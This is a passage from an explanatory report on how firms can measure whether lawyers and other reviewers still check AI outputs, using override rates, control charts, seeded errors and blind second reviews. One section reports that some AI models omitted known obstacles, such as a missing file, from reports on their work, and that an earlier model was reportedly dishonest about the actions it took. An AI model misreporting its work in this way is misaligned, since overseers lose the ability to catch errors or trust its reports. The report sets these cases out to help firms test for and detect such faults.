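Two Spanish systems have higher reported override rates than the Polish one, but people still follow them nearly all the time. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

The other system, RisCanvi, estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner, usually every six months, and enter their findings. The software then rates the risk as low, medium or high, and one of about 100 "validators" decides whether the rating fits the findings. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice department official estimates that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result in 95% of cases,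 "if not more". This figure is not a published statistic.

Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts. That makes the high agreement less alarming but doesn't fully explain it. Two people who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on only 68% if their mistakes are unrelated. To agree on 95%, they would each have to be right about 97% of the time, or tend to make the same mistakes.

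The validators and the algorithm probably make many of the same mistakes, because they start from the same interview findings. Validators may also be deferring to the rating, and the 95% figure can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by having validators rate a sample of prisoners before seeing the algorithm's result.

It is also hard to say how many of RisCanvi's ratings the validators should have changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that an outside researcher, using official data from 2014, found that more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. But a wrong prediction may still have been reasonable when the validators approved it.

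### A court that rejected nothing without AI

People can approve almost everything without any automated advice. Before testing their AI assistant for default judgments, Worledge and colleagues checked how a California court had been handling these cases without it, using a random sample of 100 requests from companies that had bought consumer debts. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment. In a separate sample of 100 requests that the court had granted, four had defects of this kind, four asked for too much money and 37 needed corrections before judgment.

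By the rule of three, no rejections in 100 requests means the court's underlying rejection rate on these grounds was probably below 3%. The six defective requests are more informative because they can be used to estimate the court's detection rate. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the full formula gives an upper limit of about 39% for that rate. In the Stanford experiment, law students working without AI rejected 79% of cases with such defects. If the court's staff had done so at the same rate, the chance of all six getting through would have been about 1 in 12,000.

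The students had advantages that the court's staff lacked: an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The staff could have as little as four minutes, which is less than five seconds a page for an average case file of about 55 pages. The students also wrongly rejected about a fifth of the cases without such defects. The audit doesn't show whether court staff missed the six defects or noticed them and let the requests through.

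If this court had started counting reversals only after introducing the AI assistant, and staff had accepted every "satisfied" recommendation, an auditor might well have blamed automation bias, even though staff had already been approving everything without the assistant. Before introducing AI, an organisation should therefore measure how often its reviewers reverse the previous stage of work.

Before a law firm adopts AI, its senior lawyers usually review coding done by junior lawyers. Suppose they reversed 1% of the juniors' privilege calls and now reverse 1% of the model's. If the model and the juniors make similar numbers and kinds of mistakes, the AI has probably not made the senior lawyers less willing to object. A fall from 6% to 1% under the same conditions would be a reason to suspect that it has.

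### Whose overrides help

A reviewer who never overrides can do less harm than one who changes many correct labels, so a manager also needs to know whose overrides improve the results.

Economists studied this question before language models were widely used. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 firms that had introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could override the test's rating, but those with higher override rates hired people who left sooner.

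*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to be less likely to overreact to striking events.

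Both studies were about predicting what people would do later, and such predictions are hard to improve on by looking at a file. Document reviewers can often find the right answer on the page, so more of them should be able to override well. But they probably differ in skill too. If a firm simply tells everyone to override more, its weaker reviewers will add mistakes along with the corrections it gets from the better ones.

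## Falls in the override rate over time and after a model change

An override rate rises and falls from week to week even when the model, the documents and the reviewers stay the same. Suppose the lawyers in the supply-contract case review 500 relevance labels a week and override an average of 49, or 9.8%. By chance alone, they might override 42 one week and 57 the next. A manager who asks them to explain every chance change like this will get wrong explanations.

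### Separating a real fall from chance

A control chart plots the rate for each period between two limits, and a point outside the limits suggests something has changed. The limits usually lie three standard errors above and below the baseline rate. For a baseline p and n outputs per period, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a baseline of 9.8% and 500 outputs a week, the standard error is 1.33 percentage points, so the limits are about 5.8% and 13.8%. If nothing changes, the weekly rate will fall outside them about three weeks in a thousand. If the lawyers' average drops to 5.1%, the weekly rate will fall below the lower limit about four weeks in five, so the manager will probably notice within a week or two.

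The baseline should come from weeks when the manager had separate evidence that the lawyers were checking the AI's decisions. If they were already skimming during the baseline period, a steady override rate afterward would show only that they were still skimming at the same rate.

The limits also assume 500 independent decisions. If the documents come in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between decisions in the same family, the 500 labels carry only as much information as about 167 independent ones. The limits then widen to 2.9% and 16.7%, and a single week at 5.1% falls within them.

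The right length of period depends on the volume of work.

| Outputs per period | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 18.7% |
| 500 | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| 2,000 | 7.8% | 11.8% |

Longer periods make smaller changes visible, but the manager has to wait longer. Output types with few overrides need especially long periods, because the lower limit is above zero only if n is greater than 9(1 − p)/p. This threshold is about 83 outputs for a baseline of 9.8% and 891 for a baseline of 1%. A team that checks 100 extracted dates a week and normally overrides 1% of them would need nine-week periods for even zero overrides to fall below the limit.

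A team with few overrides can chart the number of outputs between one override and the next. At an override rate of 1%, the average gap is about 100 outputs, and only about 5% of gaps are longer than 300. The period used for an override rate shouldn't include a model change, since the rate would then combine results from two models.

### Slow declines

A control chart tests each week separately, so it is poor at detecting a slow decline. If the lawyers' true rate falls from 9.8% to 8%, each week's observed rate has only about a 4% chance of falling below the lower limit. The manager would wait about six months, on average, for a signal.

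A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects a fall much faster because it adds up small shortfalls. The manager first sets a reference number of 44.5, halfway between the 49 weekly overrides expected at the baseline rate and the 40 expected at a rate of 8%. Each week, the manager subtracts that week's overrides from 44.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the manager resets it to zero. The manager investigates when the total passes a threshold, here 25.

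| Week | Overrides in 500 | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 9.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 9.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 42 | 8.4% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 8.0% | 8.5 |
| 6 | 41 | 8.2% | 12 |
| 7 | 38 | 7.6% | 18.5 |
| 8 | 39 | 7.8% | 24 |
| 9 | 37 | 7.4% | 31.5 |

Every week in the table is well inside the control limits, but the total passes 25 in week 9. The total was last at zero in week 2, which suggests the decline began around then. With these settings, a steady override rate of 8% triggers a signal after about six weeks on average, while a steady rate of 9.8% causes a false alarm less than once a decade.

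### Familiarity, repeated approvals and workload

If the model and the documents haven't changed, a slow decline in the override rate is a reason to suspect that reviewers are checking less. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people supervising an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve as the agent keeps asking for permission to continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar account and warns that reviewers can reach this state long before a missed error exposes it. Neither work measures how quickly the fatigue develops.

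In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people tended to rely more over time on a system that gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, but the finding is relevant to document review because a pre-filled label is a direct answer.

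Reviewers may also lose skill. In 1983, Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. Lawyers who haven't coded a document from scratch for a year may struggle to see why a label is wrong.

Tiredness and lost skill need different remedies, and a log can help tell them apart. If the software assigns documents in random order, tired reviewers will override the model less often at the end of a shift than at the start, and their override rate will recover by the next morning. Reviewers who have lost skill or grown used to the model will override it less often from month to month, at every hour of the day.

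A heavier workload can also lower the override rate without any change in the reviewers. In *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), reviewers can review outputs properly only while the total time this takes stays within the time available. Naito hasn't fitted this theoretical model to data, but cites evidence from patent offices. When promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

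Suppose our lawyers need three minutes per label and have 25 hours a week, which is just enough for 500 labels. If the volume doubles and they read half the documents properly and accept the rest unread, their detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. With a model that gets 10% of labels wrong, they still catch 40 errors a week, but they miss 60 instead of 10. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they catch, and this manager would see the usual 40. The override rate would give better warning because it would fall from 9.8% to 4.9%.

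### Six causes of a sudden fall

A sudden fall in the override rate after a model change can have at least six causes. The table starts from the lawyers' usual figures and changes one thing at a time. As before, e is the AI error rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false override rate.

| Cause | e | d | f | Recorded override rate | Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
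| Before the change | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 20 |
| The model makes fewer errors | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 10 |
| Its errors are harder to see | 10% | 41% | 2% | 5.9% | 59 |
| Reviewers trust it more and skip 40% of documents | 10% | 48% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 52 |
| Its style suits reviewers | 10% | 80% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 20 |
| Easier documents arrive | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 10 |
| The log misses four overrides in ten | 10% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 20 |

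Five of the six causes produce the same override rate, while the number of wrong labels that get through ranges from 10 to 59.

Errors may become harder to spot because a better model tends to stop making the obvious mistakes first. If an update removes mixed-up digits, which the emissions annotators usually caught, but leaves misapplied rules, which they usually missed, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if they work as carefully as before.

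Announcing that a new model is better could plausibly increase trust in it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants who accepted more of an AI's wrong advice also found it more helpful and were more willing to trust AI in healthcare. The correlations were moderate (0.43 and 0.35) and don't establish whether trust led people to accept the advice or accepting it led them to trust the AI.

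Style matters most for summaries and drafts, where reviewers make many edits that don't correct errors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra model writes more directly, with less filler, and follows the conventions of fields such as law more closely. After such an update, a firm that counts every edit as an override could see its override rate for summaries fall sharply, even if the summaries contained as many factual errors as before. The more polished writing may also make those errors harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

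Software suppliers often release a new model together with a new review screen. The new version might preselect "accept", or log a change to the main label but not to an issue tag. The manager can check the logging in a few minutes by making one override of each kind and looking for it in the log.

### An update that mentions fewer obstacles

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, show how an update can make faults less visible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's account of its safety testing. According to the card, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In two of OpenAI's tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file.

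A similar change in document review might involve 1,000 emails, 40 of which have attachments that neither the old model nor the new one can open. Both models mislabel all 40. A note that the attachment couldn't be opened appears in 36 of the old model's rationales but only 20 of the new model's. The lawyers open the attachment and correct the label when they see this note, and they catch one in ten of the other errors. After the model change, their overrides on these emails fall from about 36 to 22, and the wrong labels they accept rise from about 4 to 18, even though the lawyers are just as careful and the number of model errors is the same.

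OpenAI tested agents on longer tasks, so the size of the effect on document review is unknown. Extra instructions also substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers look for faults of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that this earlier model failed OpenAI's internal tests partly because it wasn't honest about which actions it had taken. A law firm can run its own small test by removing the attachments from 50 emails and counting how often each model mentions that they are missing.

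*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that omissions are more dangerous in a model with high test scores, because people trust it more and are less likely to look for what it left out. The paper measures the models' omissions but relies on earlier research for how people respond to them.

### Why people miss a larger share of rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In the original study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

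*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people need more evidence. A reviewer who finds a wrong label in one document in a hundred, rather than one in ten, expects fewer errors and has learned that odd-looking labels are usually right.

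Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. The largest shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

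The shift was larger when researchers told people after every decision whether they had been right. Most document reviewers never find out, so the shift may be smaller for them than in laboratory studies with constant feedback.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with simulated AI output. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and a box marked the shape the AI had supposedly identified as one. In one experiment with 208 people, the AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. Some of its mistakes were easy to catch, because the box surrounded a shape that plainly wasn't a T. People caught nearly all of these when the AI was often wrong, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time.

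This evidence is only suggestive, because each person in the 95% group saw just two mistakes of that type, and a second experiment with 587 people found a similar trend that wasn't statistically significant. Among participants whose AI was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of its mistakes, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. People's beliefs about a model's accuracy may therefore matter, as well as how often it fails.

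Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors and still miss fewer in total when errors are rarer. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' searches, people would miss 35 targets at the 50% rate and 3 at the 1% rate. Our lawyers accept 20 wrong labels per 1,000 from their usual model. With a new model that gets 1% wrong, they would accept at most 10, even if they checked nothing. Moderate improvements, such as a fall in the error rate from 10% to 4%, are riskier because weaker checking can cancel them out.

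The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies from one research programme, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases was no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan.

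*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding reviewers can fail too. Students who knew that 10% of a set of blood cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When each person is wrong more often than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often, and in this experiment seven people voting together missed more cancerous cells than one person did alone. A law firm could instead override the AI whenever any one reviewer objects. If three reviewers each missed 51.1% of the AI's errors independently, together they would miss only 13%, but they would also make more needless changes. In practice they would tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

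Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Of the images to be labelled, 20% showed cancerous cells. Some workers practised with feedback on a set with 20% cancerous cells, and others on a balanced set with 50%. Those who practised on the balanced set missed fewer cancerous cells in their real work.

A recent experiment suggests that a long run of correct labels might instead raise the override rate, by leading lawyers to change some of them needlessly. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes how 226 people sorted 150 galaxy images into two classes. A model had flagged the images as too hard to sort by itself. People whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than other people did, but not on the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively compare them to exam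 candidates who see the same answer too many times in a row and start changing correct ones.

### When a better model fails in new places

People who work with a model for months learn where it makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions about them.

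Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. In each of 150 rounds, players saw an object and an AI's verdict on whether it was defective. They could accept the verdict or pay to work out the true answer, for no net gain or loss. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

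Halfway through, the AI became 85% accurate. For some players, it made mistakes only on objects it had already been getting wrong, such as small blue squares, and they did better than before. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The same thing could happen with 1,000 labels on emails and contracts. Suppose the old model makes most of its errors on contracts, so the lawyers check contracts closely and catch 90% of the errors there, but skim emails and catch only 20%. The new model makes half as many errors, mostly on emails.

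| | Errors in contracts | Errors in emails | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 |
| New model | 10 | 40 | 17 | 33 |

If the lawyers never change a correct label, their override rate falls from 7.6% to 1.7%. They miss more errors than before, but a manager who knew that the new model was twice as accurate would find the drop reassuring.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for the second. The second model was always better overall, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Modern language models start from far more data, so their scores may be much higher.

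Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a large one could make the model noticeably less accurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty to individual users and improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

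A law firm that buys its model can't retrain it this way, but it can find out where the new errors are and tell its reviewers. Players in the game recovered because they saw the result of every round. Lawyers rarely get such feedback, so they could go on much longer trusting the model where it now makes errors.

### Finding the cause

Suppose our lawyers switch to a new model. They override 196 of 2,000 labels (9.8%) in the four weeks before the switch and 102 of 2,000 (5.1%) in the four weeks after. The fall is far too large to be due to chance. The manager makes some test overrides and confirms that the log still records them all.

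The manager next runs both models on the same 1,000 documents from the earlier weeks, half emails and half contracts, for which careful reviewers have already settled the right labels without seeing the AI's. The old model gets 100 wrong and the new one 60. Of those 60, the old model also got 45 wrong, and the other 15 are new errors. The new model is therefore right on 885 of the 900 documents that the old model got right, which gives a compatibility score of 98.3%.

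If the lawyers had worked as before, an error rate of 6% would have given an override rate of 6.7%. The better model therefore accounts for 3.1 points of the 4.7-point fall.

The manager then adjusts for case mix. Since the change, emails have made up 60% of the documents instead of half, and the lawyers have overridden 3.5% of labels on emails and 7.5% on contracts. With the old even split, those rates would give 5.5% overall, so the larger share of emails explains another 0.4 percentage points of the fall.

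| | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 9.8% |
| Expected with the new model and unchanged reviewers | 6.7% |
| Observed, adjusted to the old case mix | 5.5% |
| Observed | 5.1% |

The remaining gap of 1.2 points between 6.7% and 5.5% could be due to chance, because the sample of 1,000 documents and the four weeks of overrides both carry some uncertainty. It could also mean that the lawyers now catch fewer errors.

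Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the queue as a test, can show why the override rate fell after a model change if the firm was already using them before the change. In the earlier weeks, the lawyers caught 80 of 100 seeded errors copied from the old model's mistakes. The manager now seeds 100 more of the same kind and 100 based on the new model's mistakes. The lawyers catch 78 of the first group and 60 of the second.

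The lawyers are therefore about as careful as before, but the new model's errors are harder to see. A detection rate of 60% and an unchanged false override rate of 2% would give an override rate of 5.5%, which matches the adjusted figure. If the lawyers had instead trusted the new model more, they would also have missed more of the old kind of error.

The manager still has to rule out other changes made on the same Monday, such as a new quota. The best way is to bring the old model back for four weeks and have the software randomly assign each document family to one of the two models. The lawyers override 97 of 1,000 labels from the old model and 55 of 1,000 from the new one, so the new model caused the fall. If they had overridden only 50 or 60 of the old model's 1,000 labels, the manager would have looked for a change in the lawyers or their working conditions.

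Such a test needs about 490 independent labels per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.8% to 5.1%. It needs nearly 4,000 per model to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 9.8% to 8%.

Random assignment works less well when trust is the suspected cause, because lawyers who see good labels from the new model may come to trust all labels more, including the old model's. Comparing the two models would then hide the effect. A staggered rollout avoids this by giving the new model to one team a few weeks before another. If the first team's override rate falls by 4.7 points and the second team's by 0.4, the new model probably accounts for the 4.3-point difference. With only two teams, though, an event that affects just one of them, such as a senior lawyer leaving, can distort the result.

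The model's error rate fell from 10% to 6%, which should have cut the wrong labels our lawyers accept from 20 to 12 per 1,000. Instead they accept about 24, because the new errors are harder to see. Given the sample sizes, the manager can't be sure that the true figure is above 20, but can be fairly sure that it is above 12. The override rate has almost halved, with no sign that the lawyers are accepting fewer errors. They need to see examples of the new model's mistakes, and retraining them to pay attention would be a waste of time.

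### When the rate does not fall

A real improvement in the model should usually lower the override rate, so a rate that stays the same also needs an explanation. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the lawyers still override 9.8% of labels. Out of every 1,000 labels, 40 are now wrong and the lawyers override 98, so at least 58 of those overrides must change a correct label.

If reviewers still catch 80% of errors, they correct 32 labels per 1,000 and change 66 correct labels to wrong ones. They also miss 8 errors, which leaves 74 wrong labels per 1,000, compared with 38 before the update and 40 if they had accepted all of the new model's labels. The manager would see an unchanged override rate even though the number of wrong labels had nearly doubled.

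People sometimes widen their idea of what counts as an error when clear errors become rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which participants sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became less common, participants began to put borderline items into it. Lawyers reviewing documents for relevance also see many borderline cases and get little feedback, so they may start to override debatable labels when obvious mistakes become rare. However, in recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias against reporting rare targets but did not reliably reverse it.

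Lawyers may also keep correcting for a fault that the old model had. If it regularly overlooked attachments, they may have learned to mark emails with attachments as relevant, and may go on doing so even though the new model reads attachments properly. These needless overrides would be concentrated in the kinds of documents that the old model often got wrong.

Another, harmless explanation is that a firm with a better model may stop sending every label to a person and ask its lawyers to check only the least certain ones. If the 400 least certain labels in every 1,000 contain 36 of the 40 errors, the error rate in the lawyers' queue is 9%, and careful reviewers will override 9% of what they see. Pesenti and colleagues show how much this kind of selection can change the mix of items in the queue. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods each sent about 10% of all images to a person, but between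 38% and 48% of the images in the rare class. To compare the two models fairly, the firm would need its lawyers to review a random sample of all the new model's labels, including those the firm now accepts automatically.

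## Checking reviewers with known errors and blind second reviews

An override log gives a firm only the override rate, but the harm from poor checking depends on the AI error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate. A firm can estimate all three by collecting evidence that the log doesn't contain.

Suppose the lawyers in the supply-contract case have reviewed 10,000 relevance labels and overridden 510 of them, or 5.1%. In a blind second review, another lawyer codes a random 1,000 of the documents without seeing the AI's labels or the first decisions. The AI was wrong on 100 of them, so the whole set should contain about 1,000 wrong labels. A senior lawyer then rules on a random 200 of the 510 overrides and finds that 130 were right, an override accuracy of 65%. If that rate holds for all 510, the lawyers caught about 330 of the 1,000 wrong labels, a detection rate of 33%, and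 changed about 180 of the 9,000 correct labels, a false override rate of 2%.

These two checks are enough when the AI is often wrong. But if the AI gets only 1% of labels wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten errors, and the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If correct overrides made up 0.5% of all labels, the detection rate could be from 27% to 93%.

Seeding errors avoids this shortage because the firm can plant as many as it needs and count how many its reviewers correct.

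### Planting errors step by step

The best errors to plant in a review are the model's own mistakes found in blind second reviews. Mistakes from the override log would be too easy to catch, because reviewers have already caught them.

A firm with too few real mistakes to test its reviewers can plant errors of its own. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that put plausible wrong figures in financial briefs, such as the figure for an earlier period, another company's figure, or a number with two digits swapped. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in scientific papers and reports that creating good errors also required deleting text. In one case, the deleted text was a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

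| Output type | Possible seeded error |
|---|---|
| Relevance label | "Not relevant" on an email whose attachment discusses the contract |
| Privilege call | "Not privileged" on legal advice that one manager forwarded to another |
| Extracted date | The date of signature in place of the effective date |
| Summary | A notice period of 30 days instead of 90, or no notice period at all |

The errors should also vary in difficulty. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has subtle, clear and blatant errors of each type. A trial run can show how hard each error is to catch. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of error on 21 people who were using an AI assistant for everyday decisions. Six people noticed when an answer broke one of their stated requirements, but only one noticed when an answer contradicted its source. The researchers dropped the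 second kind because so few people would have caught it. A law firm should keep such errors in its programme, because it most needs to know about the errors that nearly everyone misses.

The firm must then decide how many errors to plant. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, putting a false threat into 1% to 4% of bags. If our lawyers review 500 labels a week, a rate of 3% gives 15 planted errors. A higher rate produces results faster, but it takes more of the lawyers' time and makes the AI look worse than it is.

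Each seed needs to look like an ordinary output. If the software shows a rationale and supporting passages, the seed needs them too, and they have to support the wrong answer. A "not relevant" label above a paragraph explaining why the email matters would give the test away. Like the airport screeners, the lawyers can know that errors are planted, as long as they don't know where.

A seed should change only the AI's output, not the client's document, because the document is evidence. After the reviewer decides, the software restores the real output and sends the document to a colleague for ordinary review. It also excludes seeds from the override rate and from any data used to train the model. Before the firm hands over documents, the software should confirm that no seeded label remains. Otherwise, the firm could disclose a privileged document because a reviewer accepted a planted "not privileged"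 label.

The number of seeds determines how precise the result is.

| Seeds caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

At 15 seeds a week, our lawyers would need more than three weeks to reach 50. If the manager splits those 50 evenly among five output types, each gets only ten, too few to conclude much about any one type.

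Seeded errors measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, but not how often they make needless changes. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. A law firm can similarly track how reviewers handle outputs that a blind second review has confirmed as correct, or calculate the false override rate from override accuracy.

Seeds placed in the reviewers' queue also can't test earlier filters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. A law firm could do something similar by adding documents it knows are relevant before the model selects what reviewers will see.

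### Results from airport screening

Airports use a form of seeding called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a similar message for screeners who fail to respond in time.

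In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted threats therefore help predict who will find real ones, although an earlier study they cite found this link in only one of its two data sets.

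Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their average score on the planted images. A law firm should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones, unless the seeds closely resemble the model's real mistakes. Seeds are better for comparing teams or periods than for estimating exactly how many real errors get through.

Telling individual reviewers apart also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images.

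A standard formula predicts how adding seeds affects reliability. If one set of seeds has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so doubling a set with a reliability of 0.7 raises the reliability to 0.82. If four of our lawyers shared the 500 weekly labels and the airport's figures applied to them, each lawyer would see fewer than four seeds a week and would need more than a year to see 214. A small team can use seeds to judge how well it checks overall, but will rarely have enough to rank its members.

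### Objections to planted errors

Seeds can look artificial, so reviewers may catch them for the wrong reason. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the planted threat. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects, such as a bomb inside the heel of a shoe, were no easier to find than others.

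Seeded errors could be easier to spot in documents. If a planted date appears nowhere in the contract, a reviewer can reject it with a text search. Using another real date from the same contract avoids this.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise particular seeds. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%, because high scores also make it harder to distinguish between screeners. A law firm can refresh its seeds with errors from each new blind second review, so that they also reflect the current model's errors.

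Planted errors may make reviewers more vigilant and so change the miss rate the test is meant to measure. If a model gets 1% of labels wrong and the firm plants errors in another 3%, reviewers meet about four times as many errors. People tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Airports count this as a benefit, because real bombs are rare. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, balanced practice images reduced misses when they were mixed in with the real work, much as planted errors would be.

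If a firm always plants errors, the extra vigilance is part of how its reviewers normally work, so the result reflects their usual performance. If it plants them for only one month a year, the result will probably overstate how well reviewers perform in the other eleven. A firm could measure the effect by randomly assigning reviewers to planted-error rates of 1% or 4%, then using a blind second review to compare how many of the model's own errors each group caught.

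Instant feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system tells a screener that no fake threat is present, the screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A lawyer who overrides a label and learns that the label wasn't a seeded error might conclude that the AI was right. Reporting the results once a week would avoid this.

### When the second reviewer is wrong

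The reliability of a blind second review depends on the second reviewer's accuracy, especially when the model makes few errors. Suppose the model gets 1% of yes-or-no labels wrong and the second reviewer independently gets 5% wrong. They will disagree on about 5.9% of labels. A manager who counted every disagreement as a model error would estimate the model's error rate at almost six times its true value.

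A third lawyer should therefore settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. The senior lawyer who rules on past overrides should not know this either, and should see the document with the two competing answers in random order, because knowing that a colleague made the change could influence the ruling.

Even very experienced lawyers disagree about relevance. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues followed barristers working on a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit with a testing budget of about €3 million. The barristers worked in pairs, and each also coded 10% of their partner's documents. Pairs agreed on 56% to 97% of the shared documents, depending on the category.

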